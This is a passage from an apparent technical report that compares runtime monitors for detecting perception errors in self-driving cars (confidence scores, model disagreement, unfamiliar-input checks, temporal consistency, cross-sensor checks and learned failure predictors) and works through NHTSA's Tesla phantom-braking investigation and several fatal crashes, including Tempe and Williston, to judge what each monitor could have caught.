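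The confidence monitor did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. At the threshold that worked best on separate tuning data, it detected 98% of the errors but also flagged 99% of the error-free frames. According to the study, this is probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one object with a very high score. Averaging the score over four frames did not help.

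Confidence scores are more useful when software learns from the whole set of them. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small network to predict from a camera detector's scores whether it had missed anything in the image. They used two detectors and two sets of road images, KITTI and the larger, more varied BDD100K. The AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85, and at the chosen thresholds the network failed to flag 17% to 42% of the images with errors. The study doesn't report false-alarm rates.

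### Disagreement among models

If several models give different answers for the same scene, at least one is wrong. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured disagreement among four lidar networks that had the same design and training data but started training from different random values.

Their first measure concerns the position and size of the box that each network draws around a car. The overlap of two boxes is the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones. The disagreement is

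*u* = 1 − (average overlap over all pairs of boxes).

Suppose three networks draw the same 4.5-metre-long box, and the fourth draws a box of the same size one metre further forward. Three of the six pairs overlap completely, and the other three have an overlap of 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. The average overlap is 0.82, so *u* is 1 − 0.82, or 0.18. The second measure is one minus the average confidence score, where a network that finds nothing scores 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 give 0.35.

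In this study, an error was a detection that did not match a real car. The first measure separated wrong detections from correct ones fairly well on KITTI, with an AUROC of 0.92 for nearby cars and 0.85 for distant ones, but less well on nuScenes, where the figures were 0.73 and 0.66. When Patel and Jung tried to keep wrong detections below 1% of those accepted, the thresholds that passed their test in a new condition also rejected at least 71% of the correct detections, so a driving system that relied on such a filter would lose most of the real cars its networks had found.

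The study did not test missed objects, and disagreement between networks is poorly suited to detecting them. The four networks produced a joint detection only if at least three found the car. If all four missed it, there were no boxes to compare.

Running a single network repeatedly is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run and measures how much the results vary. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on nuScenes with a system that goes straight from camera images to a planned path. The paper counted a planned path as an error if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds, so the test covers planning as well as perception. The AUROC was 0.64. At a threshold that detected half of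 these errors, 87% of the alarms were false.

#### Why models share mistakes

If four models each miss 10% of objects and their errors are independent, all four will miss about one object in 10,000. But models trained on the same data do not make independent errors, because they learned from the same pictures and human labels and lack the same examples. If the training set has no pictures of overturned lorries, starting each model from different random values does not supply them.

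The main driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes, with relatively few in bad weather, according to *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). Models trained on them may all do badly in fog, possibly in the same way.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measuring this overlap directly, as the share of results in each image that every model gets wrong in the same way, averaged over all images. Suppose an image contains 20 objects and three models miss 4, 5 and 3 of them. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a given object less than 1% of the time. If all three models miss the same two objects, the share is 10%, and comparing the models will not reveal either miss.

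### Unfamiliar and degraded images

Another approach ignores the detector's output and checks whether the scene resembles the data on which the detector learned. A common method converts each frame into a list of numbers that describe its content, then measures the distance to similar lists from the training data:

*d* = average squared distance to the *k* most similar training frames.

The monitor raises an alarm if *d* is too large. Other methods train a network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and treat a badly rebuilt image as unusual. Most of these methods are designed for programs that give a whole image one label, and few exist for object detection, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026).

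Yatbaz and colleagues tested the distance rule with *k* = 50 on the same nuScenes frames as the confidence score, using error-free frames for comparison. The AUROC was 0.617. At the threshold chosen on tuning data, the monitor detected 66% of the errors but also flagged 51% of the error-free frames.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that unfamiliar images carried a higher risk of error for a driving perception system. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect predictor of errors. A detector may work well when there is a strange building beside the road, and it may miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car on an ordinary street.

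Monitors that look for a degraded view, such as Tesla's degradation detector, have a similar weakness. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained several programs to predict a camera detector's misses on BDD100K from the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and the image's brightness, blur and contrast. A decision tree correctly flagged a miss in 19% of all images and raised a false alarm in 21%, while random guessing gave 20% and 24%. The study's own monitor raised false alarms in only 1.4% of images, but it correctly flagged a miss in only 1.8% and failed to flag misses in about 40%. The number of detector errors implied by the published figures varies between monitors, so small differences in their results mean little. Still, conditions such as darkness and slight blur were evidently poor predictors of whether the detector had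 missed something.

### Consistency over time

Physical objects keep their identity and move continuously, so some sequences of outputs cannot be right. A monitor can apply rules such as these to each tracked object:

- raise an alarm if the label has changed more than *m* times in the last *n* frames;
- raise an alarm if the measured position is more than a distance *ε* from the predicted one;
- raise an alarm if the object disappears while nothing is hiding it.

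The position rule takes time to detect an error. If an object's predicted speed is wrong by *v*, the gap between its predicted and observed positions reaches the tolerance *ε* after *ε*/*v* seconds. With a tolerance of 0.6 metres to allow for sensor noise, a speed error of 1 metre per second takes 0.6 seconds to trigger an alarm.

Engineers have used rules like these for years. Earlier researchers called them model assertions, and a typical one flagged a car that appeared, vanished and reappeared in successive video frames. Other researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true always, eventually or at some earlier time. A program can check such statements automatically, but it first has to turn sensor data into facts such as "there is a pedestrian ahead". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous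 Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that this step fails when perception is itself the problem, because it requires additional trained networks, which are often brittle. They instead compare a network's internal description of a scene with descriptions of reference scenes.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) presents a monitor that estimates from images how well a scene has satisfied rules about the recent past, and attaches a statistical guarantee to each estimate. The guarantee held on recorded Waymo drives, but that test does not show how many perception errors the rules detect. No recent study appears to give both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for consistency rules on road scenes, so their performance is less well documented than that of the other kinds of monitor.

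Consistency checks look for changes in the software's output over time, so their main limitation is that they miss errors that stay the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, measures how consistently the software labels each sign and notes that a system that always gives the same wrong label scores 100%. A missed object has no track to check unless the software detected it earlier and then lost it.

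### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can detect an object that the first missed entirely. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a rule for comparing a driving system's detections with raw lidar data. The software flags any cluster of lidar points above the ground that matches no detection, and any detection supported by too few lidar points. Either source may be wrong, so the software treats each mismatch as a reason to check further. A second model examines the camera image only if the mismatch recurs several times within a set period.

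How often a cross-check between sensors could work depends on how often the sensors fail together. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested separate camera and lidar detectors on 187,544 labeled objects in the nuScenes dataset. Both detectors found 38% of the objects, only the camera found 9%, only the lidar found 22%, and neither found 31%. Detections that overlapped too little with the real object counted as misses, so a looser rule would give lower miss rates.

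From these figures, one can calculate how many of the camera detector's misses the lidar detector would have exposed.

| Distance from the car | Objects the camera detector missed | Share of those that the lidar detector found |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 19% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 43% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 77% | 24% |
| All distances | 54% | 42% |

The lidar detector found 60% of all objects but only 42% of those that the camera detector had missed. If the two detectors' errors were independent, these figures would be the same. Distance explains part of the difference, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. Lidar also helps most at close range, where a fast car has the least time to react. At 70 mph, a car covers 50 metres in 1.6 seconds.

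Both detectors also missed the same object more often when it was a pedestrian (37%) or a bicycle (46%) than when it was a car (23%). Cao and colleagues did not count how often one sensor reported an object that was not there, so their study gives a detection rate for this kind of monitor but no false-alarm rate.

Some faults affect every sensor at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not help when a fault arises before the software combines the data, for instance when frames freeze or arrive late.

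### Networks trained to predict misses

The last kind of monitor is a second network that learns to recognise when the first is likely to fail. Engineers run the detector on labelled drives, record which frames contain a miss, and train the second network to predict those frames from the detector's internal signals. On the road, it computes

*p* = *g*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ),

where each *e* summarises the detector's internal activity in one recent frame, *g* is the second network, and *p* is the estimated probability that the detector has just missed something. The monitor raises an alarm when *p* exceeds a threshold. This can work for an object that has no confidence score, because the object may still have affected the detector's early processing.

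*TRIM* focuses on a monitor of this kind that uses four frames, covering 1.5 seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues ran it on the same frames as the simpler monitors, so the results are directly comparable.

| Monitor | AUROC | Error-free frames flagged when detecting 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance from training frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Second network, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
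| Second network, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The second network was the best of these, but it was still far from usable alone. At a threshold that detected half of the errors, it also flagged 24% of the error-free frames, giving roughly 460 correct alarms and 1,220 false ones. Detecting 90% of the errors meant flagging 64% of the error-free frames. The monitor also predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, though some of that success may come from errors that had already begun and continued.

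Keser and Knoll obtained higher figures with camera detectors. Their second network had an AUROC of 0.84 and 0.91 for the two detectors on KITTI, and 0.72 and 0.80 on BDD100K, better in each case than the confidence scores alone. In its most sensitive result, it flagged 97% of the images with errors. The other scores for that test imply that about three in ten of its alarms were false, but they don't show what share of the error-free images it flagged. The studies also defined errors differently, with Keser and Knoll counting a miss anywhere in the image and Yatbaz and colleagues counting only misses in the corridor ahead.

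The final stage of *TRIM* takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so computing power is not the obstacle. A harder problem is that the second network learns from recorded misses, so it has the same difficulty with rare objects as the detector it monitors.

### Averages and rare objects

Calibrating the confidence scores does not solve that problem. For example, suppose 10,000 detections have a score of 0.9, of which 9,950 are of ordinary objects and 50 are of rare ones, such as horse-drawn carts. If 9,000 of the ordinary detections are right and all 50 of the rare ones are wrong, exactly 90% are right overall. The scores are then perfectly calibrated on average, even though every detection of a rare object is wrong. The calculation also leaves out missed objects, because it includes only detections.

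An overall error rate is the average of the error rates in each condition, weighted by how common each condition is, so a condition that makes up 0.5% of the test can change the overall rate by at most 0.5 percentage points.

Patel and Jung used clear-weather scenes to set a threshold meant to keep wrong detections to about 10% of those accepted. In the rain scenes, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. The AUROC stayed about the same, so engineers who looked only at that measure would have missed the problem. The rain scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

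Testing each rare condition separately takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *α*, engineers need at least about 3/*α* independent samples, even if none contains an error. For a limit of 1%, that is about 300. Frames from one drive are not independent, because frames half a second apart show the same objects from almost the same position. The part of nuScenes that Patel and Jung used contains 150 recordings, only 24 of them in daytime rain. Of their 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they treated every frame as independent, but only five did when they counted recordings instead.

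The human labels also introduce error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels omitted 41.5% of the objects. Some real misses therefore go uncounted, and some apparent false alarms may be correct. Keser and Knoll's monitor, for example, raised an alarm over an image with distant vehicles that nobody had labelled.

### False alarms

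Even a low false-alarm rate per check can be intolerable in a car. A monitor that checks perception ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of those checks raise a false alarm, the driver gets 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Reducing that to one every ten hours would require a rate of one in 360,000 checks. None of the monitors above comes close to either rate while still detecting a useful share of errors.

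Dangerous errors are also rare, so most alarms are false even with a good monitor. If a car makes one dangerous perception error every 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 90% of these errors, a rate of 36 false alarms an hour would produce 40,000 false alarms for each correct one. A rate of one false alarm every ten hours would still produce about 110 for each correct one.

The figure of 36 alarms counts each check separately, but a driver would notice fewer events because errors in successive frames are correlated. A shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing to the next check, it lasts ten checks on average, and the 36 alarms merge into 3 or 4 events of about a second each.

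Correlation also makes it less effective to wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 28,000 hours. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing at each check, 81% of false-alarm events last for at least three checks, so about three an hour remain. A longer wait removes more of them but leaves less time to brake, as Uber's action suppression did. Real perception errors also persist, so a monitor that fails to flag a missed pedestrian in one frame will probably fail to flag her in the next.

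Xiong and colleagues therefore counted a run of consecutive alarms as one event and measured how many dangerous episodes their own monitor, a second network, detected at fixed false-alarm rates. With one false alarm every two minutes, the better version detected 34% to 54% of the episodes, depending on the planning system. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. They could not measure performance at one false alarm an hour because the test drives totaled only 50 minutes. Of the collisions they predicted, 11% to 21% involved an object that the planning system had not detected.

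Limiting alarms to dangerous errors is sensible but leaves few examples for training a monitor. Salvi and colleagues repeated their test with only one type of error, a missed car in the area directly ahead. One monitor raised false alarms in 77% of images. Their own monitor raised false alarms in only 3% but detected none of the missed cars.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does in response. A driver might tolerate a quiet chime every few hours and might not notice a small reduction in speed, but false alarms that trigger hard braking on a motorway would need to be much rarer.

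### NHTSA's phantom-braking investigation

The largest public record of unneeded braking comes from PE22002, an investigation that NHTSA opened on 16 February 2022 into an estimated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had complained that the cars slowed suddenly for no visible reason while adaptive cruise control was on, either by itself or as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. NHTSA treated this as separate from automatic emergency braking, which sounds a warning when it activates.

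The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. It announced the decision three days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's closing document (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 in total after removing duplicates.

Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds. This could range from ordinary braking, at about 1.5 m/s² (10 mph in three seconds), to nearly an emergency stop (20 mph in one second). Many reports came from fast roads on sunny days with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries.

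Even this many complaints can correspond to a low rate of false alarms. If each car used cruise control for 50 hours a year over four years, there was one complaint for every 5,400 hours of use. If drivers reported only one in a thousand cases of needless braking, it happened about once every five hours, far less often than false alarms from a monitor that raises 36 an hour.

Complaints to NHTSA began to rise in late 2021, and the agency says some of Tesla's data was consistent with the removal of radar earlier that year. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, including news of the investigation, so the decline does not measure how much the software improved.

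NHTSA based the closure on "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The closing document does not identify what triggered the braking or give a rate per mile or hour. It covers cars whose drivers could press the accelerator, so it cannot show how dangerous the same slowdowns would be in a car without a driver. It also does not address whether the updates that reduced unnecessary braking made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles.

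## What a monitor would have caught in each crash

A runtime monitor could have changed the outcome of these crashes only under three conditions. There had to be some sign of the error that software could read, and it had to appear early enough for braking to help. The fallback, whether a chime, a gentle slowdown or an emergency stop, also had to work after the alarm.

### How early an alarm has to come

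The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*,

where *v* is its speed when braking begins and *a* is the deceleration. At 45 mph (20.1 metres a second) and 7 m/s², the braking limit Uber had set, *d* is 20.1² / 14, or about 29 metres. A car that kept its speed would cover those 29 metres in 1.4 seconds, so 1.4 seconds before impact is the last moment to brake. At 74 mph the distance is about 78 metres, or 2.4 seconds of travel.

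The formula assumes that full braking begins at once, but Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car would cover about 26 metres before reaching full braking and another 16 before stopping. The total of 42 metres makes the deadline earlier, at 2.1 seconds before impact.

These deadlines are half the time a car takes to stop, because a braking car averages half its starting speed. The NTSB seems to have used the full stopping time at Tempe. It calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under the hardest braking the road allowed, and that an attentive operator would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. But the car left the curve 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 21 metres, so the operator had roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking. The board's estimate that she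 had two to four seconds to react is therefore cautious.

The table compares the deadlines, at 7 m/s², with the earliest sign of trouble in the published records.

| Crash | Speed | Distance to stop | Last moment to brake | Earliest known sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | 18 mph | 5 m | 0.6 s | 2.0 s: software loses the pedestrian's track |
| Culver City | 21 mph | 6 m | 0.7 s | 3 to 4 s: vehicle ahead leaves the lane |
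| Tempe | 45 mph | 29 m (42 m with Uber's jerk limit) | 1.4 s (2.1 s) | About 4.9 s: pedestrian moves when the software predicts she will stay still |
| Philadelphia | 71 mph | 72 m | 2.3 s | 2.0 s or earlier: car ahead has swerved out of the lane |
| Williston | 74 mph | 78 m | 2.4 s | None recorded |
| San Antonio | 75 mph | 80 m | 2.4 s | No sensor data |

Slowing down can be enough to avoid someone who is crossing the road. If the Uber car had begun braking fairly gently, at 2 m/s², 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached Elaine Herzberg's path 1.3 seconds later than it did at a steady 45 mph, and would have been travelling at 22 mph. At her walking pace she would have covered another 2.3 metres by then, a little more than the width of the car, and would probably have been clear. The same braking begun 2.6 seconds before impact would have delayed the car by only half a second.

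Slowing also helps when the obstacle doesn't move. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB considered what would have happened if the Ford had begun braking at 1 g about 45 metres from the stopped Honda. It would still have hit the Honda, but at about 39 mph instead of 74. The board cites research by Doecke and colleagues that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

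### Verdicts by crash and type of monitor

In the next table, "yes" means that a monitor would have had a readable sign early enough for braking to matter, not that it would have prevented the crash. A verdict is "documented" if published records show the sign or its absence, "inferred" if it is reasoned from those records, and "unknown" if the published data are insufficient to decide.

| Crash | Confidence scores | Labels, positions and tracks over time | Second sensor | Image quality | Driver's attention |
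|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Probably not, inferred | Probably not, inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, documented |
| Culver City | Probably not, inferred | Possibly, inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, documented |
| Tempe | Unknown | Yes, documented | No, inferred | Unknown | Yes, documented |
| San Antonio | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, documented |
| Philadelphia | No, documented | Possibly, inferred | Too late, inferred | No, documented | Phone use missed, documented |
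| Teslas in glare, fog or dust | Unknown | Possibly, inferred | None in use, documented | Missed or late, documented | Unknown |
| Cruise and the bus | Unknown | Yes, inferred | No, inferred | Unknown | No driver |
| Waymo and the towed pickup | Unknown | Yes, inferred | No, inferred | Unknown | No driver |
| Waymo and the pole | Probably not, inferred | No, inferred | No, inferred | Unknown | No driver |
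| Cruise and the pedestrian, before impact | Unknown | Yes, documented | Unknown | Unknown | No driver |
| Cruise and the pedestrian, dragging | Unknown | Yes, documented | Possibly, inferred | Unknown | No driver |

The table omits networks trained to predict misses and monitors that compare several models, because judging either would require running it on the original sensor data. It also omits the Delray Beach and Warrenton crashes, because there is no detailed public account of what the sensors detected.

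The confidence column contains no "yes", partly because companies rarely publish confidence scores, so it is weak evidence against confidence monitors in general. The only published score for the road ahead comes from the Philadelphia crash. It would not have helped a monitor because it stayed at 0 whether or not the software registered a stopped car.

The other documented negative finding from the Philadelphia crash also covers only one kind of monitor. The Ford's checks for a blocked camera gave normal readings, but a different image monitor might have flagged the darkness.

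### Tempe and Williston

At Tempe, the amount of warning would have depended on the monitor's rule. The most sensitive rule would have compared Herzberg's position with the prediction that she would stay still. With a tolerance of 0.6 metres, it would have gone off about 4.9 seconds before impact. A rule that allowed no more than two label changes in two seconds would have gone off at 3.8 seconds, if it counted the switch from the radar's "vehicle" to the lidar's "other". The strictest rule, which required two labels that could not both be true, would have gone off at 2.6 seconds, when the software labelled her a "bicycle" after earlier labelling her a "vehicle".

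Even the strictest rule would have raised an alarm before the deadline of 2.1 seconds before impact, but with only half a second to spare. Uber's braking design made that deadline unusually sharp. After it, stopping would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, so the system would have begun its one-second suppression and then slowed the car only gradually. With an alarm two seconds before impact, the brakes could still have stopped the car in time, but under Uber's rules it would have covered most of the remaining distance without braking hard.

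All three rules also assume that the monitor kept its own record linking her successive detections.

The Tesla's data from the Williston crash show no detection of the trailer, so a monitor probably had no confidence score or track to check. It could have used only a weak candidate detection or a radar echo that the software had discarded, and the data do not show whether either existed.

There was also less time. The front of the truck entered the Tesla's path only two to three seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.4 seconds to stop. Hard braking starting two seconds before impact would still have cut the car's speed to about 29 mph and delayed its arrival by nearly a second. By then, the tail of the trailer would have been almost out of the lane.

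A check on the type of road would have had far more time to act. The driver had taken manual control when the car slowed almost to a halt in Bronson, and according to the NTSB, he switched automatic steering back on about 6.2 minutes before the crash. The car's map data could have shown that the road ahead had cross traffic, and the system could then have refused to turn automatic steering on. It could have refused at Delray Beach and Warrenton too. Refusing would not have corrected any perception error, and a distracted person can hit a trailer without Autopilot, but the driver would at least have had to steer.

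### When the software ignores what it has detected

Ford's cruise control was programmed to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, so a more accurate confidence estimate would have made no difference. The same problem arises with Uber's software, which assumed that an unidentified object would stay still, and with Waymo's, which gave a utility pole a low "damage score". In each case the software had detected the object but gave it too little weight.

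These cases needed a different rule for acting on uncertain detections. One option is to slow gently while the sensors gather more evidence. Suppose a Ford travelling at 75 mph, as in San Antonio, detects a possible stopped car 150 metres ahead but can't confirm it until it is within 75 metres. If the Ford holds its speed until then, it can't stop in time, because it needs 80 metres. If it slows at 2 m/s² over the first 75 metres, it will be doing 64 mph when it confirms the obstacle, and it can stop in 58 metres.

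If the possible car had turned out to be a sign or a bridge, the Ford would have needlessly lost 11 mph in about two and a half seconds, roughly what Tesla owners described in their complaints about phantom braking. Ford's concern about false detections at long range was reasonable, but its rule removed even this mild response at the speeds where a late detection does the most harm.

The Culver City crash suggests an even simpler rule, which is to wait before accelerating when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. The Tesla had sped up from 21 to about 31 mph by the time it detected the fire truck, less than 7 metres ahead. At 21 mph it could have stopped in a little over 6 metres. That leaves almost no margin, and the car did not brake when it detected the truck. But holding its speed for three seconds would at least have made the collision much milder.

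### What the alarm would have set off

Alerting the driver is the easiest fallback to provide, but it takes the most time. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond, and they crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

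Adding two seconds to the stopping deadline for a distracted operator gives 3.4 seconds at 45 mph and 4.4 seconds at 74 mph. At Tempe, the rule that counted label changes would have met the 45 mph deadline with 0.4 seconds to spare. The rule that required incompatible labels would have missed it by 0.8 seconds. Its alarm could still have stopped the car automatically, but would probably have come too late for a distracted operator to stop it.

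Drivers may also look up and fail to notice the hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones, and drivers encounter stopped cars on a motorway even less often than that.

Automatic slowing avoids the delay of human reaction time and can begin before the software has identified the problem. That suits a monitor, which typically detects an inconsistency without identifying the obstacle. But every false alarm then affects the traffic behind.

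Emergency braking can also serve as a fallback, provided it does not share the driving system's fault. Volvo's City Safety had its own sensors and software, so Uber's labelling errors would not have affected it. The Fords' emergency braking used the same combined camera and radar data as the rest of the system. When those data showed no vehicle ahead in Philadelphia, the emergency braking had no detected vehicle to brake for either.

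The clearest monitoring success in these cases was the wheel-speed check that stopped the Cruise car while it was dragging the pedestrian. The check used a physical signal and triggered the stop automatically, without having to recognise a person.

### Would better driver monitoring have prevented more?

US investigators have mostly concluded that a driver monitor would have caught the problem in crashes involving driver assistance systems, and the crash data offer considerable support. In every such crash that the NTSB examined in detail, the driver disengaged well before the hazard could have caused a perception error. NHTSA's wider review found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in just over half of the frontal crashes for which it could measure this. An alerted driver would need 4.4 seconds at 74 mph. In 78% of the crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver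 either did not steer away or did so less than a second before impact.

The signs of inattention were also easier to read than anything in the perception data. At Williston, the longest stretch without a detected hand on the wheel was nearly six minutes. The NTSB contrasts this with a United Nations rule, then about to take effect, requiring lane-keeping systems to warn after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off after a minute. At Tempe, the operator looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes, seven of them for at least three seconds. According to the NTSB, Uber later fitted a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

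But detecting inattention is useful only if the response to it works, and alerts did not prevent either of the two BlueCruise crashes. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the screen after an alert eight seconds before impact. The Philadelphia driver received an alert 26 seconds before her crash. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit, and an alert cannot reverse that impairment.

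A stricter system could slow the car until the driver had looked at the road for a reasonable time. If the Ford in San Antonio had begun slowing at 2 m/s² when it gave the alert eight seconds before the crash, and the driver had not cancelled the braking by looking ahead for long enough, it would have reached the Honda at about 15 mph, even without detecting it. A car slowing to 15 mph in the middle lane of a motorway at night is also a hazard, so the system would have to do this rarely, and preferably while moving to the shoulder.

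Automation complacency also limits how well any system can keep a person attentive. The NTSB notes that complacency grows as failures become rarer, so a better perception system may make the person supervising it less watchful.

Driver monitoring backed by automatic slowing would probably have prevented more of the driver-assistance crashes than any perception monitor. The evidence for it is better, and it works even when the detector produces no detection. It would not have helped with the Cruise and Waymo cars, which had no driver to monitor. Either approach could have worked at Tempe, and Uber could have used both.

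### What the published reconstructions assume

Several companies and agencies have calculated how a crash might have gone differently. They mostly consider a better driving system or an attentive person, and they tend to assume that either would recognise the hazard, which is the hardest part.

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash is the most detailed. It assumed that the sensors were ideal and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed, which is close to what she did. In the simulation, the car avoided her only because she kept walking, so a pedestrian who froze would have fared worse.

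One result also seems inconsistent with the system's specifications. In the three variations that still ended in a collision, braking cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph, at least 33 mph below the car's speed when braking began. The NTSB gives City Safety's maximum reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was already slowing for a turn, which may explain the difference, but the report does not include this explanation.

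Uber's re-run at least tested recognition on real sensor data. The NTSB's calculation for San Antonio instead assumes that the Ford would start braking at the same distance as a car that just meets the new federal standard at 62 mph. The standard does not require cars to brake that early at higher speeds.

The NTSB did not assume that an attentive operator at Tempe would have noticed Herzberg as early as the radar did. It noted that the car was still coming out of a curve when the sensors first detected her, and that drivers there do not usually look beyond their own lane.

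### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who designs a monitor after a crash can make it catch that crash. The three rules for Tempe show how easy this is, because someone who has read the timeline can choose the number of label changes, the time window and the tolerance to fit it. The alarm would have come in time under all three rules, which is somewhat reassuring because the result doesn't depend on one convenient threshold, but all three were chosen with the timeline already known.

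A fairer test applies the lesson of one crash to later ones. A monitor built after Williston to look for crossing trailers would not have helped at Culver City or Tempe. One built after Tempe to count label changes would have had no labels to count in the Philadelphia data until the last 0.4 seconds, and the label on Waymo's pole probably never changed. Comparing an object's predicted position with its actual one does better. That check applies to Tempe in 2018 and to the Cruise bus collision and the towed pickup five years later, where the vehicle ahead apparently did not move as the software expected. The last two cases are inferences, because neither company has published the predicted paths.

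Ford's driver-monitoring camera, which tracks gaze, was the kind of improvement the NTSB had sought after Williston, but repeated short glances and a phone held in the line of sight defeated it in 2024.

A rule that catches later crashes must also avoid frequent false alarms, because one that goes off constantly will catch nearly everything. If a label-change alarm had gone off on just 1% of the Uber fleet's roughly 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, it would have produced about 500 alarms for one fatal crash. That would have been acceptable if each alarm had only slowed the car gently, but 500 emergency stops could well have caused injuries of their own. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those followed unneeded braking.
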